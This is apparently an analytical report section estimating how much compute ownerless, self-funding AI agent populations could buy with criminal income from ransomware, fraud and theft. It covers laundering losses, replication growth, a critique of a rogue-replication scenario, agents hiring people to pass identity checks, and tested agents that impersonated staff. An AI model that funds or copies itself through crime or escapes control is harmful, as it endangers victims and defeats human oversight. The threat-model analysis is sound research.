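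For a serving cluster, the main risk is losing the deposit. Suppose the agents sign for a year at the normal price and pay a quarter in advance, which covers the last three months. If the supplier cuts them off after $m$ months and keeps the deposit, the share of their money that bought computing power is

$$\frac{m}{m+3}$$

That is 50% after three months, 67% after six and 75% after nine. A supplier that suspected something might also charge more or demand payment for the whole year in advance.

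A group that rented a training cluster on a one-year contract and used it for only six weeks would get about 12 cents' worth of computing per dollar. If it kept the cluster for half a year and used the other months for experiments, it would get 67 cents' worth, as in the previous case. Finding a supplier at all is harder.

The table applies to money that has already been laundered. I used my judgement to estimate the chances of finding a supplier and to choose a low and a high case for each purchase.

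| Purchase | Chance of finding a supplier | Computing power per dollar spent | Equivalent premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few chips, by the hour | 90% or more | 60–80 cents | 25–67% |
| 64 to a few hundred chips, for a year | About 50% | 50–75 cents | 33–100% |
| Thousands of linked chips, for months | Under 10% | 12–67 cents | 50–730% |

The chance of finding a supplier should stay separate from the discount, because the agents keep their money if the search fails. Multiplying the two would imply that agents could buy a training cluster at a very high price, when they more likely could not buy one at all.

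## What each level of wealth would buy

A group of agents that has laundered its money and found a supplier still has to decide what to buy. The table starts from five levels of net income, before the cost of running the agents, and prices a copy of Kimi K3 at $15,900 a year. The next three columns show how long the group would have to save its entire income for something bigger:

- further training on the scale of Cursor's programming model ($24 million)
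- all the R&D compute behind a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro ($110–210 million)
- a training budget like Anthropic's in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at $4.1 billion from press reports

| Net income a year | Copies of K3 | Further training | R&D compute for a V4-Pro-sized model | Anthropic's 2025 training budget | Similar criminal income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 63 | 24 years | 110–210 years | 4,100 years | Operator of an average extortion group |
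| $10 million | 630 | 2.4 years | 11–21 years | 410 years | Operator of a leading ransomware gang, at best |
| $100 million | 6,300 | 3 months | 1.1–2.1 years | 41 years | LockBit's leader, over several years |
| $1 billion | 63,000 | 9 days | 6–11 weeks | 4 years | North Korea in 2025 |
| $5 billion | 310,000 | 2 days | 8–15 days | 10 months | None known |

The last column is based on the money criminals keep, which is less than they take. North Korea probably kept $1.1–1.3 billion of what it stole in 2025, if it lost the same share of the other coins as it did of the Bybit coins. On similar assumptions, it kept $2.5–3.9 billion in 2026, its record year, but even that is less than the amount in the bottom row.

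The copies in the second column include those that earn the money. If a group with $10 million needs 500 copies to find and attack its victims, it has only 130 left for anything else. The group may also get less than a dollar's worth of computing power for each dollar. If it gets 50–75 cents' worth, $10 million runs 310–470 copies of K3. It could run about seven times as many copies of V4-Pro, a weaker model.

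A small buyer may also get less out of its chips. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), by aistack, a benchmarking project of the research centre imec, describes K3 running on eight B300s. They served 16 sessions at once, or two per chip, whereas vLLM served three per chip with its own software. At two per chip and $5.45 per chip-hour, a copy would cost $23,900 a year. The 16 sessions were also slow, producing only 122 tokens a second in total. A newcomer's results could easily be closer to aistack's than to vLLM's.

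The $820 million of ransomware payments traced in 2025 would have covered a fifth of Anthropic's training budget for that year, and North Korea's $2.0 billion of thefts would have covered about half. The gap has since widened. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on R&D. That is at least $4.5 billion, and the ransomware payments traced in 2025 would have covered about a month of it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

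### Three cases, changing one input at a time

The number of copies a group can run depends on four inputs:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{gross takings} \times \text{share kept} \times \text{computing power per dollar}}{\text{running cost per copy}}$$

In the middle case, one group takes in $50 million a year, keeps 70% of it and gets 63 cents' worth of computing power per dollar. It can run about 1,400 copies of K3. Each of the first four rows below changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values.

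| Input | Low | Middle | High | Copies at low value | Copies at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross takings | $10 million | $50 million | $2.0 billion | 280 | 55,000 |
| Share kept | 52% | 70% | 89% | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Computing power per dollar | 50 cents | 63 cents | 75 cents | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Running cost per copy | $23,900 | $15,900 | $8,000 | 920 | 2,800 |
| All four together | | | | 110 | 167,000 |

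Gross takings affect the result far more than any other input. They change it by a factor of 200, compared with three for running costs and less than two for the other two inputs. Better data on how much a single group could take would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on launderers' fees.

The high case assumes that a group that stole $2.0 billion would keep 89% of it, which is unlikely because the group would attract more attention than a ransomware gang. If it kept 55%, the low end for the Bybit theft, it could run about 103,000 copies.

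In the middle case, the group has $22 million worth of computing power a year. It could almost pay for one training project like Cursor's if it ran no copies, but it would need 5 to 10 years to match the R&D compute behind V4-Pro. In the low case, the group has $2.6 million worth, enough for about a hundred copies and some light fine-tuning. In the high case, it has $1.3 billion worth, enough to cover V4-Pro's R&D compute at least six times a year. But it would need a supplier for thousands of linked chips, and it probably has less than a 10% chance of finding one.

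### Growth by reinvestment

Suppose each agent earns more than the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues requires and spends the whole surplus on new copies, each of which costs a year's running expenses. The population's yearly growth is then roughly

$$g = \frac{y - c}{c} - \ell$$

where $y$ is net income per copy, $c$ is the yearly running cost of a copy and $\ell$ is the share of copies lost during the year. If a copy earns $30,000 and costs $15,000, the surplus pays for one more copy, which is growth of 100%. Losing 40% of the copies reduces that to 60%. A thousand copies would become 1,600 in a year and 10,500 in five.

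If 40% of copies are lost each year, each copy has to earn $21,000 to keep the population steady. If each earned only the $15,000 it needs to break even, the population would shrink by 40% a year. A group that pays its rent monthly can start new copies much sooner than the formula implies.

The formula treats income per copy as fixed, but it would fall as agents competed for the same victims. The earlier model of criminal takings, in which the exponent $e$ measures how strongly total takings respond to more attacks, gives

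$$y = y_0\left(1 + \frac{N}{M}\right)^{e-1}$$

Here $y_0$ is what the first copies earn, $N$ is the number of copies, and $M$ is the number of copies needed to carry out as many attacks as human criminals do now. For ransomware, $M$ is about 19,100 if a copy does as well as the average attacker, because 70% of $820 million, split among that many copies, is about $30,000 each.

| Copies | Income per copy stays at $30,000 | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 0$ |
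|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 5 years | 10,500 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| After 10 years | 110,000 | 16,600 | 7,800 |
| Eventual limit | None | 19,900 | 8,200 |

At the limit of their growth, the agents together net $170 million to $420 million a year, but they spend all of it on rent and on replacing lost copies. To train a model, a group would have to stop growing well before that point and save the surplus.

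Fraud could support many more agents because the market is much bigger. With $36 billion from investment and romance scams and $e$ at 0, the same calculation gives a limit of about 360,000 copies. It assumes that a copy of K3 could make $30,000 a year by deceiving people and that scammers keep as large a share of their takings as ransomware gangs, but nobody has shown either. Starting from a thousand copies, reaching 360,000 would take more than twelve years even if the number grew by a constant 60% a year.

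Growth of 60% a year is also slow by the standards of the AI industry. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power because newer chips suit the work better. A population growing at 60% would lose about two-thirds of its share of that capacity every year.

### Ånestrand's hundred thousand rogue AIs

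The best-known attempt to quantify a population of this kind is a fictional scenario, Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress. In it, a developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. People release copies with a little cryptocurrency and instructions to make money, and some copies end up working only to pay for more copies of themselves. About 100,000 are running by November 2026, and about a million by April 2027.

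About 70% of the rogue AIs in the scenario focus on earning money. Another 20%, initially funded by states, wage cyberwarfare. Many still follow their original instructions, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them any more, which is close to what "ownerless" means here.

If every one of these agents had to pay its own way, they would need the following sums.

| | 100,000 copies | 1 million copies |
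|---|---|---|
| Yearly running cost, V4-Pro | $220 million | $2.2 billion |
| Gross takings needed, V4-Pro | $250–420 million | $2.5–4.2 billion |
| Yearly running cost, K3 | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Gross takings needed, K3 | $1.8–3.1 billion | $18–31 billion |

Running 100,000 copies of K3 would therefore cost two to four times as much as all the ransomware payments traced in 2025. Running a million would cost at least half the middle estimate for investment and romance scams worldwide. For V4-Pro, 100,000 copies would cost a third to a half of the ransomware total. Gifts from the people who launched the copies would at first reduce the amount they had to raise, but a few hundred dollars would run K3 for only about a week.

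Enough chips exist to run a million copies of K3, which would occupy about 330,000 GB300s, more than a fifth of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts at the end of 2025. Supply would hardly constrain V4-Pro, since Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion copies of it at once.

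The speed is harder to believe. Going from 100,000 to a million in five months means doubling about every six weeks, and reinvestment at the rates above would be far too slow for that. Ånestrand's agents also get help from hackers and dishonest cloud providers, who spread the weights of a much better model in early 2027, and the existing population switches to it.

November 2026 has passed, and no population of ownerless agents of any size is publicly known. The largest group of misbehaving agents on record, the roughly 1,200 involved in the Hugging Face attack, belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the agents that probed its website and impersonated its staff in October were also company-owned and under test, in an evaluation by a firm called Trajectory Labs. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* describes something closer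 to an ownerless population, servers that reinvest according to inherited rules, but its experiment used a replica of the market.

Laboratory evidence suggests why. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute measured a rise in self-replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts at it. The lack of attempts is reassuring about agents that might escape on their own initiative, but it is much less relevant to agents that somebody releases deliberately, which is how Ånestrand's scenario starts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found agents significantly weaker at tasks that need strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of adversaries, all of which a criminal needs to stay in business for years.

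Surveys of victims weakly support the same conclusion. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A poll of individuals would miss most ransomware, which hits organisations, and could easily miss a small rise in fraud.

Crime figures can rule out a high-revenue population of ownerless agents much better than a low-revenue one, so how reassuring the lack of evidence is depends on which model the agents would be running. If ransomware were funding 100,000 copies of K3, tracing firms would have seen payments at least triple. The same number of copies of V4-Pro, funded by $250–420 million from assorted scams, would be undetectable in an estimate that ranges from $9.6 billion to $110 billion.

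### From wealth to danger

Agents in the top row of the wealth table could still do harm, and those in the bottom row would not match a leading developer, so the table should not be read as a scale of danger.

Some serious harms cost almost nothing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. A group with $1 million a year could pay for a thousand such attempts, and it would not need to train a model because GLM-5.3 is free to download. Human criminals can afford $1,000 too, so for harms of this kind the ownerless agents add to an existing threat.

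More money would let agents attack more targets at once. It would also let them hire people, which may matter more than a slightly better model. At the wages Conti paid, $10 million a year would employ about 450 people, who could open bank accounts and sign contracts. In Ånestrand's scenario, hiring people is one of the ways rogue AIs get past the identity checks governments introduce.

The specialised model is probably the purchase that deserves the most attention. Ånestrand assumes that rogue AIs could improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act), and considers this a severe limit. But further training on the scale of Cursor's goes well beyond light fine-tuning, and a group with $100 million a year could use three months' income to pay for similar training aimed at hacking or persuasion. It would still need good training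 data and someone willing to rent it the chips.

The cost of matching a leading AI developer is rising quickly. In 2023, a group with $1 billion a year could have spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on computing power. At the rate Epoch AI reports for the third quarter of 2026, $1 billion would be a fortieth of Anthropic's annual spending. To keep pace, the group would have had to quadruple its income every year, whereas ransomware income has been flat for two years.

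In absolute terms, though, the same money buys more ability each year. The price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that prices are falling faster than they did for any earlier transformative technology. Rising rents could slow this decline. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. But if prices kept falling at this rate, abilities that cost $10 million a year to run now would cost $1 million in two years, and the group in the top row could afford them.

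An ownerless group with a constant income would become more capable while falling further behind AI developers. The danger it poses to a small hospital with old software depends on its absolute ability. But its relative ability determines whether it could compete with AI developers or hold out against a state that has their best models, and even $5 billion a year looks inadequate for either.

### One large sum or a steady income

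The table treats $100 million as a yearly income. A group could also get its money in one theft, and $30 million at once buys different things than $10 million a year for three years.

For running copies, a steady income is usually better than a lump sum. At today's price, $30 million pays for 1,900 copies of K3 for a year. If the price of the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, about the rate from 2023 to 2025, $10 million a year would run 630 such copies in the first year, 1,900 in the second and 5,700 in the third, more than four times as much work for the same total. A group with the full sum could also wait for lower prices, but it would have to keep the money safe in the meantime, and nearly half of the Binance haul was frozen, seized or returned within a month.

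A windfall of $200 million could cover the R&D compute needed to develop a V4-Pro-sized model. A group saving $10 million a year would take up to two decades to save that much, and the model would be obsolete by then.

Companies can spend more than they earn by raising money against future income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan to build infrastructure costing far more than their current profits. An ownerless agent can hardly do the same, since no ordinary lender will lend against its future ransom income. A group of agents earning $100 million a year can therefore spend much less than a start-up with the same income.

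Windfalls are also unreliable, as North Korea's record shows, so they are better suited to paying for a training run than to covering rent every year. But the agents would have to find a supplier for thousands of linked chips soon after a theft, while investigators around the world were trying to trace it.
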